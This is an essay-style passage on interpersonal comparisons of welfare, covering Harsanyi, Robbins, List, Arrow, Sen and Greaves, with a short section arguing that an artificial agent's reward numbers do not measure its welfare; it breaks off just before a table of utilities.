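# Interpersonal comparison of welfare: can another agent's state be placed on one's own reward scale?

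## Welfare, utility and reward scales

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement about how one person's welfare compares with another's, for example that Ann is better off than Bob, or that she would gain more from a gift than he would. Welfare here means how well a life or a moment goes for whoever is living it. People make these comparisons daily, but economists and philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what, if anything, could justify them.

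The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines holding a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot attend and deciding which friend should have it. If the friends are Ann and Bob, giving the ticket where it does the most good requires him to compare their gains in a common unit. Knowing that both want to go is not enough. Learning that Ann would give up a good dinner for the ticket and Bob would not doesn't help much either, since Ann may care little for dinner. He could avoid the comparison by tossing a coin or giving the ticket to whoever asked first, but then he would no longer be deciding by total benefit.

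### Three theories of welfare

What the giver would be comparing depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the usual division of welfare theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

For a hedonist, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration, so a Benthamite giver would ask how strongly and for how long each friend would enjoy the music. One old objection is that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no single feeling of pleasantness in common. If that is right, it is hard to compare even one person's own pleasures.

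On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises a 1995 argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who concluded that comparing welfare on this theory means comparing how far the world matches each person's preferences, not anyone's state of mind or body. An objective list theory holds that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Comparing Ann's welfare with Bob's would then mean comparing how much of each good they have. Some of this can be observed, which is an advantage, but someone must still decide how to weigh a friendship against a piece of knowledge, and whether the same friendship benefits Bob as much as Ann.

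These theories can disagree about a comparison even when all the facts are known. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, an experience machine gives users any experience they like without their noticing the machine. Suppose two women want to write a great novel. One writes it, and the other has exactly the same experience on the machine. A hedonist would say they are equally well off, while a desire theorist would say the real novelist is better off because only she got what she wanted.

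Economists mostly switched to measuring welfare by preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the difficulty of measuring pleasures and pains, especially when comparing those of different people, whereas anyone can observe choices. Whether preferences also let economists compare welfare between people depends on what kind of number a utility is.

### From preferences to numbers

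A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The function is ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Bob's ranking of three outcomes is the same whether they get 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, so it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between the first and second is bigger than the gap between the second and third. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so they can be compared.

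Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only the order in which an agent ranks them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries can reveal more. They assumed that an agent can rank any two lotteries and does so consistently. They also assumed that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to the agent. Their last assumption was that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them. An agent who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function.

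We can build the function by asking the agent to choose between outcomes and lotteries. Suppose Bob most prefers y, in which he gets the ticket, and least prefers x, in which Ann gets it and he gets nothing. In a third outcome, z, Ann gets the ticket and Bob gets a recording of the concert. We assign 1 to y and 0 to x, then offer Bob either z for certain or a lottery that yields y with probability p and x otherwise. The value of p at which he is indifferent is the number for z. If it is 0.5, this means that the step from x to z is worth as much to Bob as the step from z to y. By Harsanyi's general test, an agent's gain in going from A to A′ exceeds the gain in going from B to B′ exactly when the agent prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. This follows from writing out the two expected utilities and rearranging the terms. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected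 that such numbers only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance, but Harsanyi disputed this.

But the 1 and the 0 at the start were arbitrary. Any other two numbers would have worked as long as y got the higher one, and z's utility would still have been halfway between them. More generally, we can multiply all of Bob's utilities by a positive number and add a constant. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It changes the expected utility of every lottery in the same way, so Bob ranks all lotteries as before. We therefore can't use Bob's choices, however many we observe, to single out one of these scales.

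Rescaling Bob's utilities does no harm when only Bob is in question, but it can change the result when his utilities are added to Ann's. If Ann gets the ticket (x), her utility is 1 and Bob's is 0. If Bob gets it (y), hers is 0 and his is 0.6. The total is 1 for x and 0.6 for y, so the sum favours x. If Bob's utilities are multiplied by 3, the total for y becomes 1.8 and the sum favours y. Nothing about Bob has changed, and he makes the same choices between outcomes and between lotteries. The recording, for example, is halfway between x and y for him on both scales, at 0.3 on the first and 0.9 on the second. The sum favours y whenever the factor is above 5/3, and neither friend's choices bear on whether the right factor is above or below that.

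William Stanley Jevons, one of the economists who brought mathematics into the field in the 1870s, made this point earlier without the formalism. In a passage that *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reproduces, he supposes that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the ratio were the same in every direction, he thought, we could never discover the difference.

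### Levels and units

So far the comparison has been one of gains. A unit comparison claims that one agent gains more than another loses, or gains so many times as much. A level comparison claims that one agent is better off than another. Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, writes them as formulas. With u for utility and i and j for two people, a level comparison has the form

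uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y),

and a unit comparison has the form

[uᵢ(x₁) − uᵢ(y₁)] / [uⱼ(x₂) − uⱼ(y₂)] = λ,

where λ is some definite number. Moral theories differ in which they need. Utilitarianism adds up gains and losses, so it needs units, and it does not matter to the sum where anyone's zero lies. A rule that favours whoever is worst off, such as the utility version of Rawls's theory of justice, needs levels and has no use for units.

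Adding 5 to both of Bob's original utilities, for example, makes them 5 and 5.6. The sum still favours giving Ann the ticket by 0.4. But Bob now has the higher utility whoever goes to the concert, so a rule based on the worst-off person would depend only on Ann's utilities.

List treats a comparison as meaningful when it stays true under every change of numbers that leaves the available information the same. What survives then depends on how tightly the people's scales hang together:

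| Changes that leave the information the same | Level comparisons | Unit comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A separate positive affine transformation for each person | lost | lost |
| One factor for everyone, a separate constant for each | lost | kept |
| One order-preserving transformation for everyone | kept | lost |
| One positive affine transformation for everyone | kept | kept |

Choices between lotteries establish only what is in the first row of the table. The other rows require a link between Ann's scale and Bob's, and much of the literature proposes what that link might be. List also describes a third kind of comparison, which uses a zero point that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain. If we know that Ann is above zero and Bob is below it, we know that Ann is better off.

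Harsanyi argues that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. If Ann in situation A is exactly as well off as Bob in situation B, and Ann in A′ is exactly as well off as Bob in B′, then her gain from A to A′ equals his from B to B′, which gives the exchange rate between their scales. The proof requires two such matches at different levels. If one person's worst situation is better than the other's best, there are no matches, and the exchange rate is left undetermined.

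### Robbins's objection

"By what factor should Bob's numbers be multiplied?" combines three questions. The first is whether there is a right factor at all, some fact about how his gain compares with Ann's. The second is whether anyone could know it. The third is what would follow, if someone did know it, for who should get the ticket. List uses a pair of terms to separate the first two. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with both it and a rival, and indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact as to which is correct. One can accept that a claim is underdetermined but deny that it is indeterminate, and Coakley announces a position of this kind in the subtitle of *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, "Epistemic not Impossible".

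Robbins (1932), the most influential attack on interpersonal comparisons, moves between all three questions. It replied to an argument for redistribution that many English economists then took for granted. The argument's premise is that the more one has of anything, the less one values a further unit. A rich man therefore values his last pound less than a poor man values his, so moving the pound from the rich man to the poor man raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise for each person taken singly but denied that it implies anything about how two people compare. When I buy a loaf for sixpence, I show that I prefer the bread to whatever else sixpence would buy, and the baker shows that he prefers the sixpence. The theory of exchange requires both of those facts, but it does not require any comparison of my satisfaction with his.

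Robbins's main argument is that there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with B's". If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B does from £2,000, asking doesn't settle it, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test doesn't settle it either, because it measures blood, not satisfaction. Robbins grants that we compare people's satisfaction all the time, but he takes the fact that these comparisons differ from place to place as a sign that they rest on convention. For tax purposes, Western democracies assume that people in like circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Someone from another civilisation might insist that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from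 a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins says we could call this view hateful but could not show that it is false.

Economists often remember Robbins as having banned interpersonal comparisons outright, and Drakopoulos (2022), in *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, reports that most of the profession still rejects them as value judgements. Robbins's own position was milder. He begins his 1938 comment, reprinted in Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by calling the practical consequences of the disagreement "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, an article from an institute hostile to such taxes, quotes the comment at length, including Robbins's description of his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism". Robbins says in the comment that economists should go on assuming equal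 capacity for satisfaction. He asks only that they state the assumption openly, since its justification is "more ethical than scientific".

Robbins moves too quickly from "we cannot test this" to "this is ethics". The length of the metre is a convention, and nobody thinks it a moral judgement. Robbins could reply that the choice of metre cannot change which of two rods is longer, whereas the choice of a factor for Bob changes who gets the ticket. But this shows only that choosing a factor has moral consequences, not that there is no fact about which factor is correct.

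### The reply from other minds

The most common reply to Robbins is that his argument would also rule out knowing that other people feel anything. Independent Indian's *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls his scepticism a form of solipsism, the doctrine that one can know of no mind but one's own. A can no more discover by introspection that B is in pain than measure how much pain B feels, yet nobody waits for a laboratory test before believing that someone is in pain. A nurse with one dose of morphine would not hesitate to give it to a man with a crushed hand rather than a man with a splinter. If the injuries, the cries and her knowledge of human bodies are good grounds for thinking that both men are in pain, it would be odd for them to count for nothing when she judges whose pain is worse.

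Harsanyi makes this reply more specific. He argues that people's utilities differ because of their genes, upbringing and life experience, and that the psychological laws connecting these causes to satisfaction are the same for everybody. We know these laws poorly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but this doesn't make our judgements meaningless. He admits that he might have no way to tell whether admirers of some very esoteric abstract art that doesn't move him enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

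A follower of Jevons can object that the man with the splinter might be a thousand times more sensitive to every pleasure and pain. He would still cry out less at a splinter than at a crushed hand, so his behavior would fit the nurse's beliefs equally well. But the objection requires a large difference between two similar bodies with nothing to cause it. Scientists routinely reject hypotheses on that ground, although it is not the kind of test Robbins asked for. The reply therefore seems good for coarse comparisons between creatures built alike. It gives much less support to an exact figure for Bob's enjoyment of Mozart relative to Ann's, and it weakens as the two creatures become more different.

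Evidence about Bob's mind helps the hedonist more than the desire theorist. A hedonist thinks Bob's feeling has a certain strength, so evidence about his mind is evidence about the thing to be compared. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, and preferences are only a ranking of outcomes and lotteries, then someone who knew Bob's preferences completely would still not know what to multiply his utilities by to put them on another person's scale. One way to avoid this problem is to treat the strength of a preference as a psychological fact in addition to the ranking. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* defines utility in terms of that strength.

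### The reward scale of an artificial agent

In reinforcement learning, a program sends an artificial agent a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to collect as large a total as possible over time. The agent's reward scale is the scale of these numbers, or of the numbers by which it rates states of the world. Suppose a delivery robot's designers set the reward at −10 for damage to its own arm and −50 for injury to a pedestrian. These rewards guide the robot's training, but they are not necessarily amounts of harm on a common scale.

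The size of a robot's reward doesn't measure how good or bad an outcome is for the robot. If the designers multiply every reward by 100, the robot's best action in every situation stays the same, though some learning algorithms work less well with large numbers. This change would not plausibly make a broken arm a hundred times worse for the robot.

The zero point of a reward scale is also a poor guide to welfare. Suppose a cleaning robot receives −1 for every second of a shift in which it leaves dirt on the floor and 0 for every second in which the floor is clean. If the shift always lasts an hour, adding 2 to the reward for every second turns every penalty into a bonus without changing what the robot should do. If the shift ends as soon as the floor is clean, the same addition does change what it should do, because the robot now earns more by leaving some dirt and continuing to collect rewards.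 In both cases, the sign of the reward doesn't show whether a moment is good or bad for the robot.

Reward numbers can measure an agent's welfare only if it has any. A hedonist would ask whether the agent feels anything, and a desire theorist whether it wants anything and, if so, whether it wants reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that the same account of welfare applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, which would include non-human animals and perhaps AI. Philosophers may eventually conclude that the robot has welfare, but they can't establish this from its reward function. The −10 and −50 record how its designers want it to trade damage to itself against injury to a stranger, and the designers could have chosen the same figures whether the robot felt nothing or a great deal.

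## What choices and theorems can establish

Ann's and Bob's choices don't determine what factor to multiply Bob's utilities by before adding them to hers. List argues that no evidence could settle this alone, even evidence from their faces or their brains. He models his argument on one that the philosopher W. V. Quine made about translation.

Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. They assent to the sentence "Gavagai!" in exactly the situations in which she would assent to "Rabbit!", so she translates "Gavagai!" as "Rabbit!". But wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of a rabbit, so "Undetached rabbit part!" would fit just as well. Further questions don't help, since she can adjust her translation of the answers to fit either reading. Quine concluded that even a complete record of linguistic behaviour would fit several incompatible translations, and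 that there is no further fact about which of them is correct.

### Rival comparisons that fit the same evidence

List finds the same structure in utility. We observe what Bob does and how his body reacts, but not his utilities. To explain these observations, we attribute a utility function to him and add assumptions about how utility relates to what we observe, for instance that people normally choose the option with the higher utility. The utilities and assumptions together imply the observations, but the observations don't imply them, so a different set of utilities and assumptions may fit equally well.

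List supposes that we have far more evidence than anyone could collect, because any problem that remains with ideal evidence will also remain with real evidence. Complete rankings of options and lotteries still do not determine Bob's factor, so List also supposes that we can measure, on the same scale for everyone, a bodily or behavioural response that varies with utility, such as a facial expression, a heartbeat, the activity of certain neurons, or how spontaneously someone makes a forced choice.

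Suppose that getting the ticket raises Ann's and Bob's pulses by ten beats a minute each. Their pulses and choices would be the same whether they gained equally, as seems obvious, or Bob gained ten times as much and his heart responded a tenth as strongly to any given gain. A brain scan would leave the same ambiguity, because Bob's neurons could also respond a tenth as strongly.

We can exclude the rival hypothesis only by assuming that utility turns into the response in the same way in everyone. The comparisons we can then make depend on the response. If it rises with the size of a gain, we can compare units. If it rises with how well off the person is, we can compare levels. If it shows only whether someone is above or below zero, it gives us a shared zero point.

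Some people accept the assumption of equal conversion as a truth about human bodies. Harsanyi defended it in 1955 as good method. He argued that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, we have no grounds for assuming a hidden difference between them. List contrasts this with a sceptical view, which he finds in the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. On that view, the lack of a reason to assume a difference is not a reason to assume sameness, and science should assume neither.

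List is right that the evidence leaves the comparison underdetermined, but only by a strict standard, under which evidence determines a claim only if it logically implies it. Readings of 20 degrees on two thermometers wouldn't determine that two rooms are equally warm, since one thermometer might respond more weakly to heat. We would normally trust the readings anyway if the thermometers came off the same production line, because they would be built alike. Two healthy adults are also built alike, though less closely, which gives a similar but weaker reason to think that conversion is equal in both.

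### From "underdetermined" to "indeterminate"

For the comparison to be indeterminate as well, there must be no fact about whether Bob gains more than Ann. This doesn't follow from underdetermination, and List treats it as a further premise that his reader may accept or reject. Quine thought that even all possible observations would underdetermine physical theory, but he did not infer that there are no physical facts.

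Quine had a special reason for denying that there are facts about meaning beyond what behaviour could show. In its radical form, his view was that not even the speaker has private access to what he means. But List restricts his argument to utility as a state of mind, which a person experiences, if at all, from the inside. So the analogy with translation doesn't support the premise. If Ann's enjoyment has a felt strength for her and Bob's has one for him, the fact that no observer can inspect both doesn't show that neither is stronger.

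Someone who believes in indeterminacy could reply that a feeling has a strength only relative to other feelings in the same mind. Bob's toothache would then be worse than his headache, but it would not be worse than, better than, or equal to Ann's toothache. This view is coherent, but it is a claim about the nature of feeling and needs its own argument. The premise is easier to accept on a desire theory that treats preferences only as rankings, but List does not conceive of utility that way.

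### Breaking the tie

List aims to show that comparisons are possible even if we grant that they are indeterminate. He points to translation, which people do successfully. When another English speaker says "rabbit", we take her to mean rabbit because that is the simplest interpretation and the customary one. List proposes that we choose between rival utilities in a similar way, and he gives two methods.

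One method is to adopt equal conversion as a principle of parsimony, treating like responses as signs of like utility as long as the evidence permits. The other method requires only choices between lotteries. We pick two states that matter morally, such as being deprived of basic goods and having as much of everything as one could use, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everybody, which gives all the scales a common unit. If we also stipulate that everyone is equally well off in each of the two states, we can compare levels too.

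Both methods produce comparisons, but the choice between them matters more than the parallel with translation suggests. It makes little difference whether the linguist picks rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since the two always turn up together, but the factor chosen for Bob determines who goes to the concert. Suppose that going from hunger to an adequate diet is worth 40 to Ann and 40 to Bob on their original scales, while going from hunger to having everything is worth 100 to her and 50 to him. If we equate the first step, Bob's factor is 1, his gain from the ticket stays at 0.6 against her 1, and she gets it. If we equate the second, his factor is 2, his gain becomes 1.2, and he gets it.

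Parsimony has a similar problem when there is more than one response. If Bob's pulse rises as much as Ann's but his face moves half as much, we cannot convert both pulse and facial movement into feeling at the same rate for both people. Which equal rate we give up depends on whether we think Bob feels less or hides more, and parsimony does not settle that.

List calls his solutions non-arbitrary, which is fair insofar as one can give reasons for them. He acknowledges that the reasons for the reference states are moral. Robbins could accept that method without changing his mind, since its ethical assumption is explicit.

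### Arrow's theorem

If comparisons are this hard to justify, it is worth knowing how much one can do without them. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that one can do very little. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the theorem in a framework that the economist Amartya Sen later popularised. A rule takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a social ordering of the options from best to worst. There are at least two people and at least three options. Arrow's conditions on the rule are these:

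- It works for every possible list of utility functions.
- If everyone has a higher utility in one option than in another, the rule ranks the first option higher. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, that is, nobody whose preferences the social ordering follows whatever the others want.

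A further condition rules out interpersonal comparisons. The social ordering must stay the same when we replace each person's utilities, independently of everyone else's, with any others that preserve that person's ranking of the options. Arrow imposed this condition because he held that the interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". No rule satisfies all of these conditions.

For two people there is a short proof, which uses a lemma from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. They assume a slightly stronger Pareto principle, on which an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Given that principle and independence, the social ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for them, not on which options they are. Without interpersonal comparisons, we can learn from those utilities only who prefers which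 option. So either Ann wins every disagreement with Bob, or Bob wins every one, or every one is a tie.

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing an outing. Ann ranks the concert first, the film second and the play third. Bob ranks the play first, the concert second and the film third. They disagree about whether the play is better than the concert, and about whether it is better than the film. If disagreements produced ties, the concert and the film would each be exactly as good as the play, and therefore as good as each other. But both friends prefer the concert to the film, so disagreements cannot produce ties, and one of the friends is a dictator.

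Sen showed in 1970 that lotteries do not help, even though they reveal how large one gap in Bob's utilities is relative to another. Independence restricts the rule to two options at a time, and so to two numbers for each person. A separate affine transformation for each person can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order, for example 0 and 0.6 into 0 and 1.8 or into 5 and 500. Comparing one gap with another requires at least three numbers, as d'Aspremont and Gevers observe. For Bob, the recording lies halfway between missing the concert and attending it, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot use this fact to decide who gets the ticket.

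In the 1970s, several theorists concluded that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. Baccelli reports that most of their successors reject this, because giving up independence also avoids dictatorship. The Borda count, for example, gives up independence. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. With the preferences above, the concert gets 3 points, the play 2 and the film 1. If Bob came to prefer the film to the concert, the concert and the play would tie at 2, even though neither friend had changed how they rank those two.

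Baccelli grants that rules like this refute the claim, taken narrowly, that social choice requires comparisons of welfare. But he argues that relaxing independence amounts to allowing some interpersonal comparisons, whether of welfare or of something else. The Borda count seems to support him. It gives one place in Ann's ranking the same weight as one place in Bob's, though nothing in their preferences shows that the two places are worth the same. A voting official may not mind this, since a vote need not measure welfare. But for someone who wants the ticket to go to whoever would benefit most, counting places is another unsupported choice of factor.

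### What levels and units make possible

Sen kept Arrow's other conditions and relaxed the ban on comparisons. D'Aspremont and Gevers then worked out which rules follow if we can compare only levels of utility or only units of it. They also assumed anonymity, which means that the social ordering stays the same when people trade utility functions.

| What we can compare | Rules that become possible |
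|---|---|
| Nothing, even with cardinal utilities | Only dictatorship, which anonymity forbids |
| Levels only | Leximin: help the worst off, and in a tie the next worst off |
| Units only | Utilitarianism: maximise the sum |
| Levels and units | Leximin, utilitarianism and mixtures of the two |

In the second row, the size of a gain cannot matter, because stretching everyone's scale in the same way can make any gain look bigger or smaller than any other. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider a conflict between two people, one of whom is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen. They assume that people who are indifferent between all the options do not influence the result, and it follows that either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. A minimal requirement of equity rules out the second possibility, which leaves leximin. They note that this rule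 is extreme. If Ann is worse off than Bob, the smallest gain for her outweighs any loss to him that still leaves him better off than she is, even if a thousand people in Bob's position would suffer the same loss.

The third row adapts a result by the mathematician John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty, and an example shows why it holds. Suppose option a gives Ann 5 and Bob 1, while option b gives Ann 2 and Bob 4. By anonymity, a is as good as an option c that gives Ann 1 and Bob 5. Since we cannot compare levels, we can subtract a different constant from each person's utilities without changing the ranking. Subtracting 1 from Ann's and 4 from Bob's leaves c with 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and b with 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. These differ only in who gets which number, so b and c are equally good. Hence a and b, which both total 6, are also equally good. The same steps work for any two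 options with equal totals, and when the totals differ, the Pareto principle favours the option with the larger total.

Anonymity allows Ann's and Bob's utilities to be swapped, which assumes that a unit on her scale is the same amount of welfare as a unit on his. If someone first multiplied Bob's utilities by 3, the proof would still hold, but the sum could favor a different option. The theorem justifies adding utilities that are already in comparable units, but it doesn't show how to find those units.

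The sets of conditions that single out leximin and utilitarianism differ in substance only in the comparisons they allow. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow any comparisons, it is natural to assume we can compare both levels and units. They leave open which further rules this permits. One candidate adds the utility of the worst-off person to the total a second time, which requires comparing levels to find that person and units to do the addition. A moral choice between rules therefore remains even with both kinds of information, and d'Aspremont and Gevers don't claim that the dispute between Rawls and the utilitarians is really about measurement. List adds that a shared zero is also enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even if we can compare neither levels nor units in general.

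### Partial comparability

So far we have assumed that we know Bob's factor either exactly or not at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that these two extremes had received all the attention, and he analyzed the cases in between. In his best-known example, we can be sure that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome did not outweigh the suffering of all the other Romans, even if we don't know the exact rate at which to trade his welfare against theirs.

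In Sen's model, one option ranks above another only if its total is higher for every factor in a given range. Ann gains 1 from the ticket, and Bob gains 0.6 times his factor. If the factor lies between 1 and 1.5, Bob gains at most 0.9, so giving Ann the ticket (x) ranks above giving it to Bob (y). If the factor lies between 1 and 3, Bob may gain anything from 0.6 to 1.8. Then x has the higher total for some factors and y for others, so the model ranks neither above the other.

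An incomplete ranking can be enough for a decision. In the third outcome, z, Ann gets the ticket and Bob gets a recording worth 0.3 to him. This is better than x whatever Bob's factor is, because Bob gains and Ann loses nothing. In a move from z to y, Ann would lose 1 and Bob would gain 0.3 times his factor, which is at most 0.9 if the factor is between 1 and 3. So z is also better than y. If the giver can afford a recording, he can choose z even though he can't rank x against y.

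The model's two extremes are the Pareto principle and utilitarianism. If any positive factor is permissible, one option is better than another only when nobody loses and somebody gains. As the range of permissible factors narrows, the model ranks more pairs of options. When only one factor is permissible, the model ranks every pair, as utilitarianism does.

Sen's formal model takes the range as given, so the range has to be justified in some other way. The kind of evidence the nurse used in the morphine case might rule out a factor of a thousand, but it would hardly show that the limit is 1.5 rather than 1.7. That difference matters in the ticket case, where the answer changes at 5/3. Partial comparability therefore works best when the stakes are very unequal, as with Nero, and least well in close cases.

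There are also two ways to understand the range. Bob may have a true factor that we know only to be between 1 and 3. We could then assign probabilities to the possible values and maximise the expected total. If we took the average to be 2, for example, Bob's expected gain would be 1.2 and he should get the ticket. Or there may be no fact about Bob's factor beyond its lying in that range. Then there is no true value to assign probabilities to, and the question of who gains more has no answer.

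### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to get from lotteries to a utilitarian sum without assuming any comparisons. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises for a fixed population. There is an ordering of lotteries for each person, from better to worse for that person, and one overall ordering, from better to worse all things considered. The premises are:

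1. Each person's ordering satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on an agent's preferences.
2. The overall ordering satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value W of a lottery p has the form

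W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p),

where Uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of the lottery for person i and every weight aᵢ is a positive number.

The formula follows from the premises. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so W depends only on those expected utilities. By the second premise, the overall value of an even chance of two outcomes is halfway between their values. Each person's expected utility is also halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes. Uneven chances work the same way, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities, perhaps plus a constant, fits this pattern for every mixture, and the constant doesn't affect the ordering. The weights are positive because a gain to one person that makes no one else worse off must be an improvement.

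Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's. Arrow wanted a single rule that would yield an ordering for every possible list of utility functions. Harsanyi starts with one list and one overall ordering, and shows how the two must be related.

Each premise about the overall ordering has critics. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the ticket, the second premise implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as handing it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. The third premise is unattractive to anyone who values equality for its own sake. One coin toss might send both friends to the concert or neither, while another sends exactly one of them. Each friend has an even chance of going in both cases, so the premise makes the two tosses equally good if going alone is as good for each friend as going together.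 But the first toss never leaves one friend better off than the other. Neither objection is decisive, but someone who accepts either of them has no reason to accept the sum.

Even if we accept all the premises, the theorem does not fix the weights in the sum. Suppose one giver ranks x above y, and his overall ordering is represented by Ann's utility plus Bob's. Another ranks y above x, and her ordering is represented by Ann's utility plus 3 times Bob's. Both givers satisfy every premise. He could think that she favours Bob unfairly, and she could answer that Bob enjoys music three times as much as his utility numbers indicate. The theorem cannot settle this, because it doesn't separate the weight a person gets from the size of the units on that person's scale. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 3 and divide his weight by 3, every lottery keeps the same overall value.

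Harsanyi's result is often stated with each person's scale chosen so that the weights all equal 1 and can be left out. But we can choose the scales this way only if we already have the overall ordering, including how it trades off Ann's welfare against Bob's. Greaves accepts this criticism. She says that if welfare is comparable between people, the most the theorem could establish is weighted utilitarianism, in which some people's welfare might count for more than other people's. Adding an anonymity axiom would make the weights equal, but it raises the same problem as in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, because it requires us to treat equal numbers alike before we know that they represent equal amounts of welfare. Harsanyi's second argument, about an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone, relies on interpersonal comparisons more openly.

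### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which would apply even if Bob were the only person in the world. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives a utility function that predicts which lotteries Bob prefers, or which are better for him. But the method doesn't guarantee that differences in the function's values correspond to differences in his welfare.

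Suppose Bob's utilities are 0 for getting nothing, 0.5 for the recording and 1 for the ticket, so he is indifferent between the recording and an even chance of the ticket. The recording may give him half as much welfare as the ticket. Or it may give him only a quarter as much, and he settles for it because he dislikes risk, in which case his utility is the square root of his welfare. The order of the sure outcomes and all his choices are the same in both cases.

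If everyone is like this, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of welfare. Raising someone from 0 to 0.25 units of welfare would count as much as raising someone from 0.25 to 1. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and utilitarians reject it. The objection is therefore that Harsanyi's result is about utilities and he was wrong to call it utilitarianism.

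Harsanyi never quite understood the point. He replied that someone who ranks policies by the sum of these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is carrying out a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The other agrees and explains that the numbers reflect introspection.

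Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right not to see the point. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was not precise enough for the question to have an answer. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big as another needs a door twice as wide. Everybody knows what it is for one cube to be bigger than another. But "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and the answer is yes only on the first meaning. It is sensible to just pick a meaning. In her view, Harsanyi did this, or should have said he was doing it. He made the word more exact without contradicting what people already used it to say.

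Greaves considers some rival ways to make "well-being" exact. A hedonist might count the steps in happiness between two states, if there are finitely many, or use the firing rate of whatever neurons turn out to produce happiness. Greaves doubts that either would measure how much a change matters. For example, there could be many steps between two states that people regard as nearly equal in welfare. Utilities that come from ranking lotteries by how good they are for a person are at least connected to how much a change matters. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either matched these utilities all along or was indeterminate between them and something else, so in either case Harsanyi was still writing about well-being.

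This is a good answer to a critic who cannot say what else welfare might be, but a weaker one to a hedonist who thinks that feelings have definite strengths. For the hedonist, there is a fact about whether the recording gives Bob half as much pleasure as the concert, and Bob's attitude to risk doesn't affect it. Greaves accepts that the critics would be right if "well-being" already referred to such a scale. Her reply is most persuasive on a desire theory, because there is then no separate feeling that the utilities could misrepresent.

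The reply also concerns only the gaps within one person's life. Greaves sets aside how to relate one person's gaps to another's. She does treat it as a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and she takes such platitudes as evidence that "well-being" refers to something comparable between people. Robbins would have called these platitudes conventions. Even if Greaves is right, they put only rough limits on the factor for Bob, which may not be enough in the case of the concert ticket.

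## Rules that put different people on one scale

If neither evidence nor theorems determine the factor for Bob, the giver can still set it by rule. A normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that some chosen feature, such as the gap between best and worst, is the same for everyone. This requires only each person's preferences over lotteries, but the choice of feature needs to be defended.

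With only two options, preferences give such a rule nothing to work with. If the ticket must go to Ann or to Bob, each of them has one better option and one worse option, and their positions mirror each other. A rule that looks only at preferences, and favours no person and no option in advance, has to call this a tie. With more options, the rules come apart. Suppose Ann and Bob are going to spend an evening together, and their utilities are these:

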